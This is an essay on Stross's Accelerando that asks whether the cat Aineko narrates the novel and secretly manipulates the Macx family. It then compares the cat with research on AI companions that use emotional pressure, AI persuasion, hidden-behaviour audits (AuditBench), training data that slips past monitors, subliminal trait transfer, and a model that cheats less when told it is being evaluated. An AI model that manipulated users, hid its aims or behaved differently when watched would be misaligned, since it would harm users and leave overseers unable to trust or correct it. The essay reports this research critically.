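Better evidence comes from the news bulletins on the state of the solar system that interrupt most chapters. Their narrator has a low opinion of people. In the bulletins reprinted in *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, the narrator addresses the reader as "human" in "Troubadour" and as "little tapeworm" in "Elector". In between, the narrator counts the solar system's "future-shocked primates" and remarks that "the damnfool human species" has made itself obsolete. Aineko talks in much the same way. Speaking to Sirhan, it calls humans "naked apes" and says it doesn't deal in "primate politics".

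The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because nearly everybody in the novel talks like this. Manfred, for example, compares the inhabitants of New Japan to australopithecines. But the narrator calls the reader "human", which a human speaker would have little reason to do, so the narrator is probably not meant to be human.

That leaves many candidates, since by "Curator" there are about a thousand nonhuman intelligent species in the solar system. The narrator's attachment to one family points to the cat. Stross opens "Survivor" by remarking on the long gap "between successive visits to the Macx dynasty", then describes New Japan and adds, "I wonder who we'll find here?" The visitor in that chapter is Aineko, who tells Sirhan that it was about time it visited again. However, the "visits" may only be the book's returns to the family, because Stross often skips years between chapters and the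 "we" includes the reader. Aineko would also not need to wonder whom it will find, since it has come looking for Manfred.

Later in the chapter, the narrator retells Manfred and Pamela's marriage as a fairy tale that begins "Once upon a time there was a pet cat", and unusually admits to not knowing things. Pamela may have gone to fetish clubs in disguise, but "who knows?" Manfred kept the cat after the divorce "for some reason never articulated". An all-knowing narrator would know these things, so the narrator seems to be somebody inside the story whose knowledge is limited. But it would be strange for Aineko not to know them, since it tells Pamela that it carried her around in its head. If Aineko is the narrator, it may be feigning ignorance to tease the reader.

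Another possible hint comes at the start of "Troubadour", where Stross writes that Manfred's "monster" runs in his shadow, "never halting". Stross also called the cat a monster in 2013, and "never halting" is a computer scientist's joke about programs that run forever. But the monster could equally be the swarm of software agents that does part of Manfred's thinking.

### Scenes the cat did not see

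However, the narrator always describes Aineko from outside. "Router" begins with "two men and a cat" drinking in a bar that doesn't exist. In the square in New Japan, the cat is "the beast" and "the pussycat-thing", which is how it looks to Manni. The third person doesn't rule out Aineko as the narrator, because Julius Caesar also wrote about his own wars that way. The unflattering tone is a bigger problem, because the narrator says that the cat grins "hideously" and regards the family with contempt, and a self-serving memoirist would normally portray itself more favorably.

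The narrator also describes scenes where the cat isn't present. While Aineko sits purring beside Manni, the narrator reports Sirhan's conversation with Manfred's ghost in the temple of history, and stays after Sirhan hurries out, while the ghost decides whether to live again. Aineko says it can't take a copy of anyone from that temple, but it could have learned about the scene afterwards, since Sirhan remembers the conversation and the living Manfred presumably remembers the decision.

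If the cat can read or reconstruct anybody's memories, as this defence assumes, it can narrate any scene, so no scene could be evidence against the cat as narrator. But the narrator's knowledge of people's private thoughts isn't evidence for the cat either, because ordinary novelists claim the same knowledge without explaining how they got it.

The last page is the hardest to reconcile with the cat as narrator. After the cat's laugh fades, the narrator stays in the room with Manfred and Pamela, reporting what they murmur to each other and how her appraising look no longer feels hostile to him. If the cat is telling this, it either kept watching them after it had supposedly left or made the conversation up.

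Stross's own explanations also need checking against the novel. In 2009, Holbo asked him whether uploaded kittens had helped to improve the robot, and he answered, "no, unfortunately". But "Tourist" mentions kittens that the cat absorbed in its youth. Perhaps he meant only that the kittens don't explain what Aineko turns out to be. When another reader recalled differences between the magazine and book versions of "Lobsters", Stross attributed them to the five and a half years he took to write the stories. If he settled on the narrator late in that period, that could explain why the early chapters contain only faint signs of it. The text supports a nonhuman narrator fairly well, but the claim that the narrator is Aineko depends mostly on Stross's word.

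### If the cat is telling it

If he is right that Aineko is the narrator, the earlier chapters cannot confirm or refute the cat's confession that it caused Manfred and Pamela's divorce. The couple's quarrel over their embryo seems to count against the confession, and the "subtle intrusion" Manfred senses in his marriage seems to count for it, but Aineko is the source for both.

If Aineko is the narrator, the contradictions between its confession and the earlier chapters are odd for another reason, because the cat wrote both and could have made them agree. It may not have cared whether anyone believed it, but the simpler explanation is still that Stross came up with the idea of the cat as a schemer late.

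Reading Aineko as the narrator casts more doubt on the happy ending. The cat promises Manfred and Pamela that "You'll be happy together this time", and within a few paragraphs of its death the narrator shows them walking off hand in hand to join descendants who are enjoying "their sudden freedom". If the cat is the narrator, its own account is the only evidence that the promise was kept. Manfred suspects that the cat staged its death, but the cat would also have written that suspicion.

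If the survivors are simulations, as Stross wrote on LessWrong, the bargain is hard to explain. In "Survivor", Aineko needs a Manfred "who hasn't been a part of me", because its own model of him knows too much. If Aineko is running everyone in New Japan, no such Manfred exists. Its inability to rob the temple would be a pretence, and it would be asking permission from a simulation it controls. Stross's 2009 version avoids this problem by treating the story as a memoir. A real Manfred could have struck the bargain long ago, and Aineko would be remembering it with distortions. This version fits the plot much better.

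### Extinct, or alive in New Japan

Stross made his bleakest statement about the ending in May 2026, when he posted on Hacker News as cstross and warned readers never to let anyone tell them that the book is optimistic about technology. By its end, he wrote, "our entire species is extinct" and survives only as simulations or memories recalled by something "arguably not alive". He didn't say what that something was, but his earlier comments make Aineko the obvious candidate. His view had grown gloomier since 2009, when he suggested, with a question mark, that 98 per cent of humanity was extinct.

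Taken at face value, "Survivor" describes a living people. Humans have spread across a hundred light-years in spinning cylinders filled with air and soil. Sirhan supports his household on a modest academic stipend, the neighbours come round to collect their children, and Manni bleeds when the cat claws him. The narrator says that the children in the square are "all genuinely young".

Stross also plants some doubts. When Manfred leaves the temple, the narrator describes his surroundings as "meatspace, or a reasonable simulation thereof". Pamela tells him, "We're dead", although they are standing in a simulated hotel room and both of them had died. After the killing, Manfred says he is still here, then adds, "At least, this version of me thinks he's here." A first-time reader would probably take these lines as jokes about a world full of copies, but they also allow the darker reading.

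A reader can also conclude that humanity is extinct without taking the cat to be the narrator. Everyone at the family meeting, even young Manni, has died at least once and come back. Anyone who believes a restored copy is only a replica of a dead person would think the whole family is gone, though Manfred, who made his name defending uploaded minds, would say they had survived.

In the Hacker News thread *Accelerando (2005)* (eamag, 2026), readers disagreed with Stross directly. One of them, simpaticoder, argued that the book is optimistic whatever its author intended, because simulating people makes whole classes of human problems disappear. If Stross had wanted a dystopia, simpaticoder thought, he should have shown that the simulations were imperfect or degraded.

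Some characters do show signs of damaged memory. The Vile Offspring's reconstructions of historical people are given a guide when they arrive on Saturn, which warns that their memories contain "suspicious gaps". Pamela remembers hating Manfred but can no longer find the hatred. Sirhan, Rita and the neighbours show no such damage, though, so the objection still counts against the idea that everyone in New Japan is a distorted memory. Another reader in the thread was somewhat optimistic because at least something resembling humanity survives. A third had loved the futurism as a young man and recognised the book as a tragedy only when he reread it fifteen or twenty years later.

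### How readers took the cat

Readers noticed early on that the novel doesn't fully explain the cat. Dyer-Bennet (2005), in *Book Note*, enjoyed the book and minded the ending less than some people did, but conceded that "we never get any explanation of the cat". He added, "But then, does one ever, really?" As a complaint about the plot, this is only partly fair, because Aineko explains its motives at some length in the last chapter. But Stross leaves open how far to believe the cat and how a toy became capable of what it claims.

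In his essay, Holbo said he wouldn't explain about the cat, "but it's important". He read the novel as a comedy with humane values underneath, in which the Golden Rule matters most to the sympathetic characters. Part of his evidence is a remark in "Survivor" that transhumans have done no more than "superficial damage to the Golden Rule". The passage follows Manfred's thoughts, but if Aineko is the narrator, the reassurance comes from a creature that is about to buy a man's permission to kill a copy of him. Holbo had worked out that the cat was a transcendent AI using a cat's body as a puppet, and he took Stross's correction cheerfully: "Clue 2 I missed entirely. Damn."

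Another commenter on that essay, David Hobby, had wondered why humans didn't also grow into gods, since the tools seemed easy to get by the middle of the book. He answered that they couldn't without giving up the continuity of self that made them human, and that cats might manage the change more smoothly. His answer helps explain Aineko's complaint that the Macxes refuse to transcend their humanity, and it makes their refusal look less like stubbornness.

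The reading closest to Stross's own appears in Kara.Reviews' *Review of Accelerando* (2013). The reviewer sees the cat as an ally who becomes a trickster and then a thorn in the characters' side, and who has manipulated them the whole time. She concludes that an AI need not be anyone's friend, and that a real one would probably resemble Aineko or the Vile Offspring, using people when it suits its purposes and otherwise ignoring them. That description fits the Offspring better than Aineko, which returns to the same family for generations and calls them interesting pets. "Abusive", the word Stross used in 2013, implies that kind of close attention. The reviewer also found Manfred and Pamela's behaviour inexplicable even allowing for the cat's manipulation, so the late confession did not make the marriage plot convincing for her.

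Some readers still saw Aineko as a pet. HiLobrow's retrospective *Hadron Age SF (42)* calls it a "cyborg cat (maybe)" and lists it with Manfred, Amber and Sirhan among the characters trying to escape the solar system in time.

### A takeoff story without its AI

In AI safety, "takeoff" means the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The LessWrong post *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story* offers the novel to people who expect a gradual takeoff, with many competing powers and good defensive technology, but who have imagined only its early years. The poster thinks the book is unrealistically optimistic and doubts that unmodified humans would survive as well as they do in the novel, but found it about as hopeful as a coherent story of that kind could be.

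The post keeps mainly the bulletins, to avoid spoiling the family plot. In the guide for new arrivals on Saturn, it replaces the name of the intelligence that governs the city with "[spoilers]". Readers of the excerpts learn that a weakly godlike intelligence has taken over from the city's human-designed software, but not that it began as a household toy. The excerpts cover the economics of the transformation but leave out Aineko, the only AI that any of the characters know personally.

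By Stross's account, the cat is the narrator and speaks most freely in the bulletins, so cutting it out of the story still leaves its voice. The post would then be a superintelligence's own history of the takeoff, and that superintelligence would be partly responsible for the niceness. The poster answered Stross, "I indeed did not get that, or maybe forgot", and promised to keep it in mind while rereading. The other commenters mostly discussed why advanced civilisations stay at home, and compared the novel with Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which researchers accidentally revive a malevolent superintelligence. One of them still finds Stross's Vile Offspring creepy decades later, and suspects that fiction like this encouraged some readers to look forward to the singularity. None of them discussed the cat as an example of a deceptive AI.

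In the Hacker News thread of May 2026, eamag and the other participants also never mention Aineko, in more than a hundred comments. They discuss Manfred's helplessness without his software agents, companies that sue one another in milliseconds, and whether OpenClaw, an AI agent program with a lobster for a mascot, owes anything to the uploaded lobsters. Several remember the opening stories best, and one enjoyed each section a little less than the one before. They may leave the cat out because in the chapters they remember it is still a toy, or at most a rude gadget.

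## How the cat compares with real AI companions and assistants

Sony makes the robot that becomes Aineko, but after the first chapter the company is hardly mentioned again, except as a web address on the cat's flank. Manfred retrains the robot, Pamela rewires it and Annette buys it a new body. Nobody tests the modified cat, and no regulator reviews it.

The companies behind the chatbots that people confide in today train the models, run vast numbers of copies at once, and can change or withdraw them overnight. They also earn money from the conversations, so when a chatbot manipulates a user, the company may well be the one that gains. Aineko, by contrast, manipulates the Macxes for its own purposes. Stross finished the novel in 2004, years before such products existed, and a story isn't evidence about them. But researchers have since measured real versions of several things the cat does,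 so readers can see which parts of the portrait are accurate.

### Leaving a companion app

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, a partner or somebody to talk to. Most make money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies the moment when a user says goodbye. In three sets of conversations between people and chatbots, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations more than half did.

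They then audited the six most-downloaded companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and sorted the replies by hand. On PolyBuzz, 59 per cent of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The figure was 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent averages the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.

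The audit gives stronger evidence of how the apps behave than of why. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters shown on the screen. Character.ai advertises that its users create the characters, so some clingy replies may come from a character that somebody wrote as a jealous lover. That explanation fits Replika poorly, because Replika presents itself as a single caring companion. A language model might also learn possessive farewells from fiction in its training data without anyone at the company wanting them, though a company that profits from them has little reason to remove them.

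To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and the participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 American adults read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

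| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
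| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint at something unsaid kept people about six times as long as a plain goodbye. Readers rated it as more manipulative, but apparently they didn't mind much, and they were no more inclined to quit over it. People stayed after the hint because they were curious, while many of the extra messages after the other replies came from people who were angry and wrote back to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for the extra time.

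These effects are small in absolute terms. Even the best hook kept people for under two minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers who had known Jessie for 15 minutes. In another of the experiments, with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship. Guilt might, but nobody in these experiments had talked to the same companion for years.

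Aineko tries much the same tactics on Manni in the square, including a threat and the promise of a story, which works as a curiosity hook. With adults it generally prefers to leave them thinking the idea was theirs. The experiments suggest why a manipulator would choose that approach, since the mildest tactic got the most out of people and lost the least goodwill.

Companion apps are designed, for commercial reasons, to stop people leaving, but Aineko doesn't care whether a Macx keeps talking to it and goes away for decades at a time. It says it broke up a marriage to get more work out of Manfred. If he is right about the ending, it also staged its own death to get out of the family's lives, by provoking them into killing it.

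### Persuasion by volume

In the novel, Aineko is persuasive because it knows the person it is talking to, but large experiments on real chatbots have found that knowing the person adds surprisingly little to their persuasiveness.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, and measured their opinions before and after on a 100-point scale. In some conversations, the model had personal information about the person, which could include their starting opinion, their reasons for it, and nine facts such as age and party, depending on the version. Personalising the argument moved people an extra 0.43 points on average, and every version added less than one point.

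Instructions mattered more. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Extra training for persuasiveness also helped, but the methods that made the models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who are good at arguing. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments outdid the AI's average. In another experiment, 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus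 to Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the debaters, whom they had since coached. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no connection with the share of claims that were wrong.

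Aineko doesn't rely on a flood of facts to persuade people. It gives Amber, a bored and unhappy child, a few good reasons to go to Jupiter. With Manfred, it answers a couple of objections and then benefits from his assumption that it has an answer to everything.

Still, the 2025 result doesn't show that the cat's method would fail. The models in that experiment had at most a paragraph or so about a stranger, while the cat had years of Manfred's reading, letters and decisions. The topics also differed. Facts may be a good way to change someone's opinion of immigration policy, but a father deciding whether to let a cat near his son doesn't lack facts that a chatbot could look up. To test Stross's idea properly, researchers would have to give a model somebody's private records and see whether it could influence that person's choices, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that.

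The cat's claim to have steered three generations looks more doubtful beside the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, which found that the effect of one conversation, even with a very good persuader, mostly wears off. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

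Aineko, though, had far more than one conversation. It slept on Manfred's pillow, fed data to his glasses and later travelled with his daughter. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future work should test whether repeated conversations maintain or increase the effect. They also point out that their human persuaders were strangers to the audience, and that the AI might not beat someone the audience already knows and trusts, but in the Macx household everybody already knows the AI.

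A further difference is scale. A company can use one model to shift the average opinion of millions of people by two points, which may be enough to decide an election or sell a lot of a product. The cat has a handful of targets, and shifting their average opinion wouldn't help because it needs one particular man to say yes.

### Copies made from questionnaires

Pamela says that a posthuman can build a model of a person that is as capable as the original. Researchers are attempting something like this on a much smaller scale, using language models to make "digital twins". *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as a model built from one person's real answers to answer new questions as that person would. According to the paper, every twin is incomplete because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

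How closely a digital twin matches a person depends on the measure. The Twin-2K-500 dataset holds more than 500 answers from each participant. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins made from it predicted people's other answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their earlier answers only about 82 per cent of the time, so the twins reached nearly nine tenths of the accuracy that could be expected. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers tested.

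Even high accuracy can be misleading. If 70 per cent of a population would answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes will be right 70 per cent of the time without knowing anything about anyone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this pattern in tests of personality questionnaires. The models had either text from each person or the person's scores on the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure, but in many set-ups their answers stayed close to what people in general would say. GPT-4 was best at picking out individuals, but only for some traits.

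A manipulator benefits from knowing which words will work on whom, and *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) comes closest to addressing this. Language models without personal information correctly predicted a person's rating of a message between 24 and 39 per cent of the time. Personal data raised this to the low or middle forties. When a system built on GPT-5 had to predict only the direction of the rating rather than its exact value, it was right between 62 and 72 per cent of the time. That accuracy would be worth money to an advertiser, but if Aineko relied on it, the cat would misjudge Sirhan about one time in three.

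In both the novel and this research, a good model of someone needs that person's own records. A digital twin of one respondent is no better than a guess about another, just as the cat's model of Manfred doesn't fit Manni. But a questionnaire captures what people say about themselves on one or two occasions, while Manfred's devices recorded what he did every day.

Stross goes much further in what the model contains. A digital twin produces answers, and nobody has to suppose that it is conscious, but the Pamela whom Aineko rebuilds can be furious with the cat and threatens to kill it. The models also serve different purposes. *Synthetic Personalities* discusses using data that market research firms and loyalty schemes already hold, and a shop that builds a twin of a customer presumably wants to know what she will buy, whereas Aineko wants to know what Manfred will agree to.

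### Aims that an owner cannot see

The Macxes live with Aineko for decades before they learn what it wants. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours to test how well an investigator could uncover them. The 14 behaviours included flattery, secret loyalty to a particular country and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained half of the models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and the other half on documents describing it.

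At first, the models often admitted their hidden behaviour when asked. The researchers thought this unrealistic, since a capable model might hide such behaviour well, so they trained the models further not to admit it. An automated investigator, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then talked to each model within a fixed budget and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

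With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of the investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a helper model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format, where its training to keep quiet apparently had less effect. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier cases but did less well overall, and one meant to push the models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

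These scores are generous, because a real investigator with ten guesses would still have to find out which one was right, and this investigator knew there was something to find. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator would probably do better. Results also varied with the behaviour. The investigator detected a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts using conversation alone, but the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

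The Macxes don't ask Aineko what it wants until it comes to tell them, but the benchmark suggests that asking earlier might not have helped much. Pamela had worked on the cat's wiring as a hobby and still misread its intentions. Similarly, the tools that examine a model from the inside were not the most useful ones in the benchmark, though her hobby is only a loose parallel to them.

The hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* are more like the attack on Manfred's contacts that Pamela planted in the cat than like the cat's own schemes, because humans chose the aims of both the behaviours and the attack. Most of the planted behaviours are tendencies in how a model replies. A plan that takes three generations to complete would be much harder to detect, and the benchmark doesn't include one.

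Developers also try to keep bad behaviour out of their models by screening the training data. But *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Claude model, when instructed to, could write training data that passed a monitor and still made a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its makers would not want. The result resembles a Thompson hack, a backdoor hidden in the tool that builds software, which makes clean source code produce infected programs.

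Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Researchers in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic gave one model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. In a variant where the first model was obsessed with cats, the second answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The researchers reported that misalignment could spread in the same way through data that looked harmless, although only between models that share the same base.

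Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a way of adjusting a model with less computation by training a small addition to it and leaving the rest unchanged. Researchers have seen the effect in models from OpenAI and in one version each of Qwen and Gemma, but the same quirk of training could explain several of these cases.

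In the novel, the corresponding material is the kittens. Manfred had no filter to keep them out, and each upgrade carried them into the next body, along with whatever Pamela had done. A company that trains a new model on an old one's output can at least check what it is passing on, though the checks sometimes fail.

### Behaviour under observation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). A Chinese news article on the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behaved differently when monitored.

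In a small experiment described in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line at the start explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 per cent to 53.

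The post covers a couple of days' work, and peralice calls its conclusions tentative. The comparison rests on one task, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. A less sinister explanation for the drop is that a model might read the line as a reminder to do the job properly. Across peralice's wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, and the next most honest model about 30 per cent.

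Aineko's good behaviour in front of its owners looks similar at first. It plays the house pet while they watch and decodes an alien signal while they lie talking in bed. But the cat keeps up the act for years because its owners are nearly always around, not to pass a test, since nobody ever gives it one. The family would also have had trouble testing it. Peralice could run the same task repeatedly, with and without the extra line, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Annette had only one cat, which remembered every question she had asked it.
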